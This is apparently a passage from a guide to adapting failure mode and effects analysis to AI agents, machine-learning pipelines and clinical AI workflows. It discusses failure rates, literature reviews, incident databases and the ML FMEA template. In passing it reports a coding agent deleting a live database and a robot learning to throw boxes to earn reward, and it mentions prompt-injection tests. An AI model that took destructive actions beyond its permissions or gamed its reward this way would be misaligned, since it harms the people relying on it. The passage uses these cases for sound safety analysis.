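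Chance also matters, because ten is a small number. The true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 5 to 18 per thousand invoices if the system processed a thousand, or 5 to 18 per million if it processed a million. Chance therefore makes the rate uncertain by less than a factor of four, while not knowing how many invoices were processed makes it uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

The exposure also has to be limited to cases where the failure could occur. If all ten duplicates came from one supplier that sends every invoice twice, and the agent had handled 40 invoices from that supplier, the useful rate is 10 in 40. Dividing by the total number of invoices would make the failure look rarer than it is for that supplier.

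Self-driving cars have better records than most AI systems because California requires companies to report their test mileage. Pan and colleagues analysed disengagements, the occasions when a car left autonomous mode, from December 2017 to November 2019:

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

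Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, and Zoox's rate was about seven times higher. Even the rates don't show which companies are safer, because a disengagement is not a crash and the cars may have driven on different kinds of road.

Few accounts of AI failures include a measure of how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues conclude that descriptions of incidents can support a list of causes but not a failure rate, and that no public collection yet records agents' failures in use along with the number of tasks or tool calls. A team can therefore use outside sources to identify failure modes, causes and effects, but it will usually have to estimate occurrence from its own tests and logs.

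### Comparing research papers with bug reports

A literature review is often the first step, and *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, October 2026) offers a way to test it. The study compared failures described in research papers with failures that programmers had discussed on GitHub, a website where people share code and report its faults. All the failures arose in workflows, the multi-step tasks that agents carry out.

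The literature search, done in mid-2025, covered papers from the previous five years that mentioned both agents and failures, as well as the papers they cited and the papers that cited them. A paper had to describe at least one failure concretely. The search excluded ordinary software bugs and model weaknesses unrelated to a workflow. This gave 397 failure records.

GitHub searches returned about 7,000 results, which led to 5,313 different bug reports and proposed code changes. Filtering and cleaning left 995, of which 467 contained a qualifying failure. A language model split these 467 discussions into individual failures, and people checked the splits. This produced 1,196 failures from 229 projects, with no project supplying more than 9 per cent of the total.

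Li and colleagues gave each failure four labels: its type, the stage of work at which it arose, the capability involved, and whether the agent or something outside it was responsible. They first drew up the types from the papers. When several GitHub failures fitted none of them, they added a type and went back over the earlier records. They ended with 65 types.

One person did the main labelling, with a language model as a second reviewer. To check the labels, another person coded 150 of the GitHub failures and 80 of the literature records without seeing the first person's labels. Li and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for failure type was 0.65 on the GitHub failures and 0.72 on the literature records, and it ranged from 0.61 to 0.79 for the other labels. In an early trial, before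 they tightened the definitions, kappa was only 0.3 to 0.4.

Agreement between the main coder and the language model on GitHub failure types was higher, at 0.81. But the coding process also used a language model to suggest labels, which may have drawn the two together. The human check is the better guide, and it supports comparisons of large differences but not of small ones. Some of the differences were very large:

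| Type of failure | Research papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| External tool or service fails | 11 (2.8%) | 315 (26.3%) |
| Agent misuses a tool | 11 (2.8%) | 178 (14.9%) |
| Input has the wrong format | 0 | 65 (5.4%) |
| Agent runs unsafe code | 2 (0.5%) | 62 (5.2%) |
| Agent misinterprets what it perceives | 34 (8.6%) | 12 (1.0%) |
| Agent plans badly | 32 (8.1%) | 8 (0.7%) |
| System fails to generalise to new cases | 17 (4.3%) | 1 (0.1%) |

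Failures on GitHub were also more likely to arise while the agent was carrying out its task, at 77 per cent compared with 31 per cent in the papers. This gap hardly changed when Li and colleagues left out the ten largest projects, or when they kept only the 22 papers that had studied language-model agents empirically.

The gap may reflect how often things fail, or only what people write about. Programmers report what visibly breaks. A service that stops responding produces an error message, but a bad plan that leads to a plausible wrong answer may not. Researchers may find a failure of reasoning more interesting than a broken connection.

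### How far to trust a literature review

The literature covered the possible types of failure fairly well. Of the types on which the two sources differed most, it omitted only wrongly formatted input.

The papers were a poor guide to priorities. The three most common types on GitHub, one of them a catch-all for external problems, made up 48 per cent of failures on GitHub but 6 per cent in the papers. The six types that stood out most in the papers made up 34 per cent of the papers' records and 6 per cent of those on GitHub. A team that ranked its FMEA rows by how often papers mention them would have put bad planning well above failed tools and services, which were far more common on GitHub.

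A short review is riskier still. Someone who read only 40 of the 397 literature records, chosen at random, would have had almost a one in three chance of finding no example of a failed external tool, the most common type on GitHub. Reading bug reports can also miss a type of failure. Someone who read 100 of the GitHub failures would have had an even chance of seeing no planning failure.

Suppose the payment service accepts a payment from the invoice agent but times out before confirming it, and the agent tries again. The agent pays the supplier twice, although it planned the task correctly. A team that had read mostly about planning and reasoning might not think of this, but it might find a similar case in the bug reports for the software it uses.

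Li and colleagues also tested their list on later papers. Without changing the types, they coded 69 failures from 12 studies published between July 2025 and September 2026, and all but one fitted. This is encouraging, but the list includes general types for failures that fit nowhere more specific, which makes a good fit easier. Both the list and the test also drew on papers, so the test can't show whether the list covers failures that researchers don't study.

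A team that uses someone else's classification as a checklist may also miss failures that the list doesn't cover. Li and colleagues compared their classification with MAST, an earlier list of 14 failure modes in multi-agent systems, and judged that 63 per cent of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no equivalent in MAST. MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents coordinate, so a team building a multi-agent system might use both.

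The GitHub search ended between May and August 2025, and many agents now run on newer models. Those models may misuse tools less often, but outside services can still fail. The percentages will probably become outdated sooner than the list of failure types.

### Incident databases

Several public databases collect reports of AI failures. The AI Incident Database groups reports of the same event into one incident, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker adds its own classification to those incidents. The OECD's monitor gathers incidents and hazards from the news. AIAAIC, which is compiled by hand, also includes controversies. All four cover more than agents, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) found that none consistently requires the details an engineer would want, such as which tools an agent could use and whether a safeguard held.

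They built a registry to try to supply those details. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so there is no independent measure of their agreement. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

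The registry's most useful distinction for an FMEA is between realised harm, which happened to someone, and demonstrated capability, which researchers showed was possible. Both belong in a worksheet, but only realised harm is evidence that the failure has occurred in use. For example, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database, which is realised harm. Researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, but nobody documented harm to a customer, so that counts as demonstrated capability.

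The proportions in the registry are a poor guide to risk. Harm occurred in 54 per cent of the records about fully autonomous systems and 8 per cent of those about assistants, but the two groups contained different mixes of records. Researchers' demonstrations and reports of vulnerabilities, which rarely involve harm, made up 76 of the 83 assistant records and 26 of the 59 for autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group the same mix, using the whole registry, the figures were 45 per cent for autonomous systems and 42 per cent for assistants. A single research website also supplied 75 of the 336 records in their main analysis, so the counts partly reflect who publishes most.

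Incident reports are also a poor source for the controls column. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources had no information on whether a safeguard had worked. People rarely publish cases in which a safeguard stopped the failure.

### System cards and other documents

Developers of large language models often publish a **system card** with a new model, describing the tests they ran and the weaknesses they found. A **model card** is a shorter description of a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. A **datasheet** describes a set of training data, including who collected it and how.

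Documents such as datasheets can suggest failure modes. In an example from 2020, the datasheet for a smile detector's training photographs shows that 78 per cent of the people were 45 or younger. The detector may therefore miss older people's smiles, which is the failure mode to test.

A system card has the advantage of describing a particular model, but the developer that publishes it also sells the model and decides what the card includes. The developer can't have tested the model with every customer's instructions and tools, so a low failure rate on a card is not an occurrence rating for the invoice agent. *AuditMAI* (2024) cites research showing that AI documentation often omits relevant features of the system, so a model may have weaknesses that its card doesn't mention.

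### Tests and logs

Exposure is easiest to know in tests, because the tester chooses the number of trials. But a test without failures can be falsely reassuring. If the invoice agent processes 300 test invoices without a duplicate, the true duplicate rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, which would cause five duplicates a day.

A large set of tests can still miss a whole class of failures. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests that all involve an attacker hiding an instruction in text that a tool returns to the agent. Their registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. An agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still delete the wrong file during ordinary use. Red-team exercises, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, have the same gap if the team only acts as an attacker.

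Pan and colleagues recommend also testing ordinary disturbances, such as a reworded request, a slow tool or a changed data format. They suggest running the same task several times and counting how often every attempt succeeds. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten will succeed five times in a row only 59 per cent of the time, if the attempts are independent. The test record should also show whether the agent stayed within its permissions, because it can reach the right answer in an unsafe way.

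*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining several methods, including simulation, red-teaming and data from real use, because each has gaps. It also recommends testing in stages, so that early failures can do little harm. The invoice agent might begin with old invoices and no access to the bank, then prepare payments for a clerk to approve, and only later pay small bills without approval.

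Once the agent is in use, its logs become the best source for rating occurrence, or how often each failure happens. Pan and colleagues recommend that each entry link the task and system version to the tools the agent used, the permissions it had, any human intervention, and the outcome. A log that contains only errors can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because it leaves out the runs without errors.

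Logs also omit failures that nobody noticed. A reviewer can look for these by checking a random sample of the tasks that the system marked as successful. If a clerk checks 200 of 10,000 invoices marked this way and finds six wrong payments, the best estimate is 300 wrong payments in all, though anything from about 100 to 650 is plausible.

### What to ask designers and managers

Documents seldom explain why people made a choice or what they decided not to test. As in any FMEA, it helps to interview people separately and to start with actual events. For an AI system, each answer should also lead to a document if there is one:

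| Ask | Question | Document to request |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Where did the training data come from, and which people or cases are rare in it? | Datasheet |
| Designer | What did you train the system to do well on, and how could it score well but still do harm? | Training objective and test measures |
| Designer | Which mistake did you treat as worse, a false alarm or a missed case, and who decided? | Record of the decision |
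| Designer | Show me five cases it still gets wrong. | List of failed tests |
| Designer | Which users, languages or tools have you never tried it with? | Test plan |
| Manager | Who is it for, and who else will probably use it? | Product requirements |
| Manager | What would happen if you released it a month late? | Release schedule |
| Manager | Which known failures did you accept, and why? | Signed risk decision |
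| Manager | Who can stop the release, or switch the system off tonight? Has anyone ever done so? | Written authority and contact list |

Designers are the best source on a system's data, its objectives and the cases it handles badly, but they may know little about how people will use it. Managers know about deadlines and which risks were accepted, but they may have seen only an average test score. If a designer lists a known weakness that the manager who approved the release has never heard of, the team has found a failure in the release process as well as in the model.

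A company that buys a model usually can't interview its designers, but it can send the supplier the same questions and record any that go unanswered. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), which applies FMEA to a clinical process with AI support, stresses the need for AI expertise inside the hospital. It also suggests assuming that a system lacks robustness until there is evidence otherwise. The buyer's staff can still answer the manager's questions, since they decide who uses the system and who can turn it off.

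### An early audit procedure that used FMEA

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, combined documents, interviews and FMEA in a procedure for auditing an AI system before release. They wanted a company's own staff to do the audit, because outsiders usually can't see the training data or earlier versions of a model. As far as they knew, nobody had yet applied FMEA to the ethical risks of AI products in large-scale use.

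Before the FMEA, the auditors review the literature for known problems and collect the experience of designers, engineers and managers. The audit then has five stages:

1. **Scoping.** Auditors establish what the product is for, who could be harmed and which principles the company has promised to follow.
2. **Mapping.** They identify who built each part, interview those people and begin the FMEA.
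3. **Artifact collection.** They gather design documents, model cards and datasheets, and note what is missing.
4. **Testing.** They use the FMEA to choose what to test first, try to provoke the failures it lists, and update it with the results.
5. **Reflection.** Auditors and engineers compare the results with the company's principles and agree on remedies, or recommend cancelling the product.

Raji and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. In the mapping stage, the auditors find that it may exclude some autistic people and people from cultures with different customs about smiling. Possible remedies include more varied training data and leaving the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on. The other product screens reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case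 could leave a child in danger, so the audit might end the project.

The procedure's strength is that each kind of evidence guides the next. Auditors use interviews to identify possible failures, the FMEA to rank them for testing, and the test results to revise the FMEA. They also look for what a system's measures leave out, and for differences between how designers imagine a product and how people will use it.

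One weakness of the procedure is that when documents are missing, auditors may write them afterwards or have the product team do so. Such a document is closer to an interview than to a record made at the time, so it should carry the date it was written. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share the company's interests and that an audit can become a way to protect the company's reputation. Because both products are imaginary, the examples can't show how many failures the procedure would find.

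Later researchers have recommended similar steps. In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) include FMEA among their practices for governing AI, as a way to find ethical risks early. They caution that it depends on the experts' knowledge and can miss complex failures of the whole system. In *AuditMAI*, auditors also set a scope and then collect documents and other material. These recommendations are not evidence that companies' audits have prevented failures.

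### Recording the evidence and when it expires

Each piece of evidence about an AI system needs a model version, a setting, a date, an exposure and an expiry condition. A record for the invoice agent might look like this, with invented details:

| Entry | Duplicate payment after a timeout |
|---|---|
| Source | Payment log; a clerk confirmed each case with the supplier |
| Model version | The developer's full version name, copied from the log |
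| Setting | Instructions version 12; email and payment tools; suppliers in Britain only |
| Date | 1 to 30 September 2026 |
| Exposure | 3 duplicates in 12,400 invoices and 310 timeouts |
| Expires | On any change to the model, instructions or tools, on the first foreign invoice, or on 31 March 2027 |

The record gives the rate of duplicates for two exposures, about one per 4,100 invoices and about one per 100 timeouts. If the payment service becomes less reliable, the rate per timeout will predict the number of duplicates better.

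The expiry date is needed because a system can change without the team knowing, for instance when a supplier updates a model but keeps its name. Running a small, fixed set of test cases every week can reveal such a change before the date arrives.

Rates can go out of date quickly even when a system is improving. In the California data, Cruise's disengagements per mile fell by about 7 per cent a month. At that pace, a year-old figure would be more than twice the current rate.

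When a record expires, the failure mode, cause and effect should stay in the worksheet, because a new version may fail in the same way. The occurrence and detection ratings go back to "unknown" until someone repeats the tests or collects new logs.

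## Adapting FMEA to the building of a machine-learning model

Evidence about one version of a model stops applying when the next version arrives, but developers usually build both in much the same way. A worksheet about the building process can therefore stay useful longer than one about a particular model. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, April 2025) presents a worksheet of this kind. Five of its six authors worked at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and the sixth at TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company.

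Their main idea is to treat the machine-learning pipeline as a production process, with the model as its product, and to do a process FMEA of each step. Engineers can't find a fault in a trained model by reading it, as they might with ordinary software, but they can check how people chose and cleaned the training data and tested the result. In Torc's June 2025 online talk, *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, Schmitt said that a quality process would produce a quality model.

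A careful process makes a good machine-learning model more likely but doesn't guarantee one, so the model still needs its own tests and a design FMEA. A kettle factory repeats the same steps thousands of times and can compare each kettle with a drawing, whereas a machine-learning team may build only a few models a year and has no drawing of a correct one. A mistake in the training data also affects every truck that uses the model, while a worker who fits a metal disc the wrong way round spoils only one kettle. For the design side, *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* classifies the ways in which functions that rely on embedded AI can fail, using an autonomous driving feature as its case study.

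(Some researchers use "ML-FMEA" for the opposite idea, in which machine learning calculates the ratings in an FMEA. Younus and colleagues review several examples.)

### The eleven steps

Suppose a company is building a model that detects pedestrians for a self-driving truck. The truck has cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. This example and its figures are invented, but it follows the steps that Schmitt and colleagues use.

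| Step | Work on the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | Decide which scenes the model needs to learn from |
| 2. Collect data | Drive around and record those scenes |
| 3. Ingest data | Bring the recordings from every vehicle into one store |
| 4. Validate data | Look for gaps, faulty recordings and dirty sensors |
| 5. Preprocess data | Clean the recordings and convert them to common scales |
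| 6. Train model | Choose a type of model and fit it to the data |
| 7. Tune model | Adjust settings, such as how fast the model learns, and train it again |
| 8. Analyse model | Study its errors, using several measures |
| 9. Deploy model | Fit the model to the truck's own computer |
| 10. Validate model | Test that version on data it has not seen |
| 11. Analyse model feedback | Monitor how it performs on the road |

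Schmitt and colleagues list 37 potential failures across these steps and suggest controls for them. They note that machine-learning experts already know most of the controls but tend to use them to fix disappointing performance rather than to look for dangers in advance.

At the first step, a late or slow request can leave the model with outdated data. If the company asks for recordings in February and the drivers start in May, the recordings may show nobody in a winter coat and no snow at the roadside. The suggested control is to specify conditions such as the season, region, time of day and weather in the request.

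At step 4, a recording can pass an automatic check for format and missing fields and still be wrong. If someone knocks a camera two degrees out of line, a pedestrian 100 metres away will seem to be 3.5 metres to one side of their true position, about the width of a lane. Comparing the camera's measurements with the lidar's would reveal the error. Schmitt and colleagues give a similar example from aircraft, in which two independent altimeters disagree.

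Deployment (step 9) comes before validation (step 10) because, as Schmitt explained at the event, a model trained in a data centre has almost unlimited memory, while a vehicle's computer has little. Engineers have to reshape the model to fit, which in effect creates a new model, and they test that one before it goes on the road. The paper also advises against letting the model keep learning while in use, because it could then change in ways nobody has tested. If a new version performs badly anyway, a rollback feature lets the company return to an older one with known weaknesses.

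Validation can give false reassurance if the test data resemble the training data too closely. A camera that records ten frames a second produces hundreds of nearly identical pictures of the same pedestrian. If a team shuffles the frames and sets some aside for testing, the test set will contain near copies of the training pictures. Schmitt and colleagues recommend validating on an independent data set, which for the truck would mean different drives and preferably different roads.

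Once the trucks are on the road, the model's performance can decline as conditions change. The suggested controls include safety indicators with a permitted range, so that engineers notice a problem before it becomes dangerous. The model's output doesn't show which pedestrians it missed, so one possible indicator is the number of person-sized objects per 1,000 kilometres that the lidar detects but the model misses.

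### Which columns change

The template keeps most columns of an ordinary process FMEA, including the guide word, the effect on the larger system or customer, the three ratings, the RPN, the recommended actions and their owner. Schmitt and colleagues renamed four columns and filled them in beforehand:

| Ordinary process FMEA | ML FMEA |
|---|---|
| Process step | Machine-learning pipeline step |
| Failure mode | Failure mode of the model |
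| Cause | Pipeline cause |
| Current controls | Current best practice or process control |

A team that downloads the template therefore has to supply the effects and ratings for its own product. Schmitt explained at the event that severity should come from the FMEA of the whole system. A gap in the training data does no harm by itself, and the same gap could matter greatly in a truck but hardly at all in a photo album.

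Under the new headings, the failure mode column is supposed to describe the model, but some entries, such as "insufficient data preprocessing", describe the step that produced it. This is a common confusion about the level of analysis, and a team can avoid it by deciding whether the item in each row is the step or the model.

The more serious problem is that the controls column is headed "current" but already contains suggested practices when the team opens the file. A team that leaves them there will be listing planned controls as existing ones, so it should move each suggestion to the actions column until someone can show that the practice is in place.

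### The row on missing values

One of the paper's examples concerns step 5, preprocessing. Here is the published row, with a more specific version for the pedestrian detector beside it:

| Column | Published entry | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Guide word | Missing | Missing |
| Failure mode | Insufficient data preprocessing | Cleaned data contain too few rainy scenes |
| Cause | Poor handling of missing values can introduce biases | Cleaning program deletes every scene that lacks a lidar reading, and lidar loses more readings in rain |
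| Effect | Left to the team | Model misses more pedestrians in rain, and a truck may hit one |
| Control | Standard procedures for cleaning data | Written rule for missing readings; automatic comparison of the weather in the data before and after cleaning |

The published wording combines a cause ("poor handling of missing values") with an effect ("biases"). It also doesn't explain how the bias arises, which a team needs to know to choose a remedy. Suppose the company has 100,000 scenes, of which 10,000 are rainy. The lidar reading is missing from 40 per cent of the rainy scenes and 2 per cent of the dry ones. Deleting every incomplete scene removes 4,000 rainy scenes and reduces the rainy share of the data from 10 to 6.4 per cent. The loss is probably worse than this drop alone, because the deleted scenes are likely to include those with the heaviest rain.

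The suggested control would not necessarily help. "Delete every incomplete scene" is a standard procedure, and a team that follows it consistently will introduce the same bias every time. The worksheet therefore needs a test of whether the control worked, which the published row lacks. For the pedestrian detector, the test could have three parts:

1. **Check the data.** Compare the share of rainy, dark and snowy scenes before and after cleaning. This takes minutes and would reveal the fall from 10 to 6.4 per cent.
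2. **Check the model.** Before cleaning, set aside 2,000 pedestrians in rain, including some from scenes in which the lidar failed. Have people mark them on the video. Then train one model on data from the old cleaning rule and another on data from the new rule, and count how many of the 2,000 each model misses.
3. **Check the control.** Remove lidar readings from 20 batches of rainy scenes on purpose and see how many batches the automatic comparison flags. The result gives the team a detection rating with some evidence behind it.

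Suppose the old rule leads to 100 missed pedestrians and the new one to 40, so the miss rate falls from 5 to 2 per cent. Because training involves some randomness, two models trained on the same data can differ a little, so the team should train several models under each rule and see whether the gap persists. It should also decide in advance what rate is good enough. The drop is an improvement, but whether 2 per cent is safe depends on how the truck uses the detections and whether another system would catch a miss.

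### What changed in 2026

*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) adds two stages to the pipeline and provides severity, occurrence and detection criteria for machine learning. It illustrates the new stages with an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot.

**Step Zero** covers defining the problem and analyzing hazards in the whole system. The 2025 version made defining the problem part of requesting data, and assumed that somebody would do the hazard analysis separately. One author said at the event that, as a safety assessor, he would not be happy with an ML FMEA done without the hazard analysis.

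The pedestrian detector shows why this has to come first. Suppose the requirement is to detect people up to 80 metres away. If a truck travelling at 90 km/h starts to brake one second after a detection and then slows at 4 m/s², it needs about 103 metres to stop, including the 25 metres it covers before braking. The team could carry out all eleven original steps perfectly and meet the requirement, and the truck could still hit people. Asking what could go wrong with data cleaning would not reveal that the required detection distance is too short.

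The other new stage, Step 5, covers building the ground truth or reward signals. **Ground truth** is the set of answers that developers treat as correct, such as boxes people have drawn around pedestrians in pictures. A **reward signal** is a score that a model receives for its actions during training and learns to increase. Both determine what the model learns, so a mistake in either can produce a model that performs well by its developers' measures but behaves badly.

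The original pipeline had no step for this, although its developers knew that labels mattered. At the event, Krzysztof Pennar of Torc described analyses that attribute a failure to insufficient training data when the real cause is a systematic labelling error. For example, if the people who label pictures never mark pedestrians partly hidden by a parked car, the model will learn to ignore them. Recording more scenes would not help, because the same people would label those the same way. The final test would not reveal the problem either if the same people labelled its data, so the team needs a second group to label a sample independently.

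For a robot, the corresponding mistake is a reward that leaves something out. A humanoid robot that earns points only for moving boxes quickly may learn to throw them. The guide words are useful for finding such mistakes. "Done wrongly" might help the team notice that the reward counts speed but has no penalty for damage, and "too late" might help them notice a penalty that comes so long after the throw that the robot doesn't learn to connect the two.

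The new rating criteria are meant to remove ambiguities that arose when people applied ordinary FMEA scales to machine-learning development. Suppose the program that cleans the data deletes the rainy scenes from one of the 12 data sets a company prepares in a year. The cause has occurred once, but it removed 4,000 scenes, and the trucks will be worse at detecting pedestrians whenever it rains. One engineer could rate the occurrence as rare and another as constant. Detection is just as ambiguous, since it could mean finding the mistake in the data, finding its effect in a test, or having the truck detect a missed pedestrian in time to brake.

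A team can avoid these arguments by writing down what it is counting. These anchors are only an illustration, and are not the ones in the 2026 revision:

| Rating | Occurrence of the cause | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fewer than 1 in 100 data sets | Automatic check stops the data before training |
| 5 | About 1 in 20 data sets | A test before release usually reveals the problem |
| 8 | About 1 in 4 data sets | Only monitoring on the road would reveal it |
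| 10 | Nearly every data set | Nobody would know until an accident |

The lowest occurrence ratings will be hard to justify. If a company has prepared 12 data sets without finding a particular mistake, the true rate could still be as high as 22 per cent (the upper 95 per cent confidence limit). A factory can collect better evidence in a morning. Most occurrence ratings for a pipeline will therefore be judgements.

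Quality Digest, a trade magazine, has published a different approach to rating AI systems. It bases occurrence on validation results, so a model with 94 per cent accuracy has a failure rate of about 6 per cent. This rate has the advantage of being measured, but it combines all the model's errors and doesn't show how often any particular cause arises. An average can also hide the failures that matter most. If a tenth of the test scenes are at night, a detector could be wrong in 2 per cent of daytime scenes and 42 per cent of night scenes and have an overall error rate of 6 per cent.

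### How the method relates to safety standards

Schmitt and colleagues developed the method partly because existing standards tell companies to make sure that machine learning is safe without saying much about how. Four documents matter most to them. The table gives their account of what each one requires:

| Document | Subject | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI safety in road vehicles | Analyses showing that developers applied rigorous engineering and best practice to the pipeline |
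| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in any industry | An FMEA "at the process level", among other methods, with little guidance on doing one |
| ISO 21448 | Road-vehicle functions that can be unsafe without any fault | Analysis of the training process, and of weaknesses in the specification and data |
| UL 4600 | Evaluation of autonomous products | Acceptable data, suitable tools, testing that follows best practice, and robustness when the data vary |

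The ML FMEA is a process-level FMEA, so it matches TR 5469 most closely. TR 5469 is a technical report and sets no requirements, so a company can't demonstrate compliance by following it. A company should also check for a successor before citing it.

ISO 21448 deals with the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. A detector that works as designed but can't recognise a person in a costume is a typical SOTIF problem. The ML FMEA can help trace such a weakness to a step in the pipeline, such as a data request that left out costumes, but it can't replace the analysis of the road conditions in which the weakness becomes dangerous.

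Under UL 4600, a company makes a **safety case**, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its product is acceptably safe. A completed worksheet can support the claim that the team considered each step, but showing that the data are acceptable or the model robust requires test results. Schmitt and colleagues claim more broadly that the method can address "many if not all" of the activities in the most widely followed standards for autonomous vehicles. This is hard to reconcile with their own statement that the method is not a stand-alone tool.

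The 2026 paper maps the method's documents to the requirements of all four, and to those of ISO/TS 5083, which covers automated driving. One row could serve as evidence for more than one of them, which should save work for a company that has to satisfy several, though an assessor still has to check whether the row is true.

Deliberate interference is another gap. A speaker at Torc's event gave the example of a driver who hangs two drinks cans on the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for hands. He said ISO 21448 considers misuse but not this kind of change to the system, while newer AI standards also consider attempts to deceive a model. Someone could, for instance, deliberately mislabel training pictures. The 2025 paper lists a security breach during data ingestion, but mainly as a threat to sensitive information. A team that buys labels from an outside company should add a row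 for tampering.

### How much the template helps

A prefilled template is most useful for steps that a team finds dull or assumes someone else has done. Machine-learning engineers working from memory might discuss model types at length and forget to ask whether they can return to an earlier version. The template also gives the engineers a shared vocabulary with safety assessors, who already know how to read an FMEA. Schmitt said at the event that he had often seen the two groups misunderstand each other.

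The controls need more scrutiny than the failures. Many are general good practice, and some don't address the cause beside them. For the wrong choice of algorithm, the 2025 paper recommends automatic tuning of the model's settings, but tuning doesn't make an unsuitable type of model suitable. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) give better advice in their conference slides, which is to understand the problem, describe the available data, and compare several models under the same conditions. The paper also recommends quality checks for delays in bringing in data, but these don't make the data arrive sooner. For poorly chosen features (the measurements a model works from), it recommends better records, which may only help someone correct the choice later. The team should be able to explain how the control in each row would stop the cause beside it.

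Schmitt and colleagues suggest using the template as a checklist to make sure no critical step was missed. That is reasonable at the end of the work, but the team should write its own list first, just as it should before looking at a list from a language model. Companies will also need to change the steps. Schmitt expects each industry, and perhaps each company, to have its own pipeline.

The evidence that the method works comes from the people who developed it. The 2025 paper is conceptual and calls for a proof of concept. At the time of the event, Torc had been trying the method on one of its own models for several months. The 2026 paper describes it as a "proven, practice-driven methodology" and draws on experience from aerospace, industrial robotics, defence and the car industry. But examples of use can't show whether teams find more failures with the template than with an ordinary process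 FMEA, or whether their models are safer.

An independent group could test the first of these with fairly few resources. It could build a small pipeline with 20 known faults, such as mislabelled pictures and a test set that overlaps with the training data. Half of the teams would get the template and half a blank worksheet. All would have the same number of hours, and the researchers would count the faults each team found. Some of the faults should be ones the template doesn't mention, to see whether teams that use it are more likely to overlook them.

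## Adapting FMEA to an AI system in the place where it is used

Even a carefully built model makes mistakes, and whether they hurt anyone depends on what people and other machines do with its output. Suppose a model that looks for lung tumours on scans misses 10 in every 100, and a radiologist working alone also misses 10. If their mistakes are independent, the number of missed tumours depends heavily on how the hospital combines the two:

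| Workflow | Tumours missed per 100 |
|---|---|
| Radiologist reads every scan, without the model | 10 |
| Radiologist reads every scan, then the model looks for anything missed | 1 |
| Model reads every scan, and the radiologist reads only those it flags | 19 |

In the last workflow, ten tumours never reach the radiologist, who then misses nine of the other 90. An FMEA of the model alone would list "misses a tumour" with the same occurrence rating for both hospitals that use it. The item at the top of the worksheet should therefore be the workflow, with the model as one step in it.

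The second workflow is safe only if the radiologist keeps reading as carefully as before. If she starts to rely on the model and misses 30 tumours instead of 10, she and the model together will miss three. This tendency to trust an automated system too readily and check its output less is called **automation bias**.

### Putting people on the map

Radiotherapy has some of the most detailed published FMEAs of AI in use. Before treatment, staff outline the tumour and nearby organs on a scan, which they call contouring. They then plan beams that give the tumour enough radiation and spare the organs. Software can now do both jobs, but people still supply its instructions and check its work. These steps all belong on the map:

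| Step | What must be true at the end of the step | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor enters the prescription | The dose and target match the decision for this patient | Doctor enters the wrong dose, and the software plans for it correctly |
| Software outlines the organs | Each outline is within an agreed distance of the organ's edge | Metal implant distorts the scan |
| Doctor reviews the outlines | Doctor has looked at every slice and corrected any errors | Doctor approves after looking at a few slices |
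| Physicist checks the plan | Physicist has compared the dose and margins with the hospital's protocol | Physicist assumes the software has checked them |

Three of these four failures can happen when the software works as designed. The team could easily overlook the last two if it listed the reviews only in the controls column. For each review, the team should also note what the reviewer sees on screen, how long the review takes and what the reviewer believes the software has already checked.

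*Utilizing process mining in quality management* describes one clinic's analysis, which divides AI contouring into four steps carried out by staff: starting the software, choosing a template, reviewing the outlines and exporting them. But the four failure modes in its published table concern wrong outlines, distorted images, software connections and too little testing on particular diseases. The table is only a selection, but a team that used it alone would have no row for a doctor who approves a wrong outline.

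### How a model enters a clinical FMEA

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* gave an early worked example in 2022. In it, a hospital takes a scan, a model marks organs or tumours on it, and a physician interprets the result and decides on treatment. The team treats the model as a step with an input and an output, so they can list how it could fail without understanding its inner workings.

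The example uses rating scales from the American radiotherapy guidance, which anchor occurrence and detection to probabilities:

| Rating | Occurrence | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | Fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 goes unnoticed |
| 10 | More than 1 in 20 | More than 1 failure in 5 goes unnoticed |

A hardware fault gets an RPN of 5, an unsuitable input gets 30, and a model that is too sensitive to small changes in its input gets 3 × 8 × 10 = 240. These ratings are illustrative. The detection rating is 10 because, as a rule, existing checks are ignored in the first round.

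The team then draws a fault tree, in which a wrong prescription requires both a faulty output and a physician who fails to notice it. A reliable physician can therefore make up for an unreliable model. If the team lowered the detection rating from 10 to 2 for this reason, the RPN would fall to 48. The argument for using an unreliable model depends on how often physicians notice its mistakes, which the example leaves to expert judgement. The paper cautions against relying on one check alone, and recommends that hospitals regularly test the model on their own set of cases, including corrupted ones.

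### What the radiotherapy analyses ranked highest

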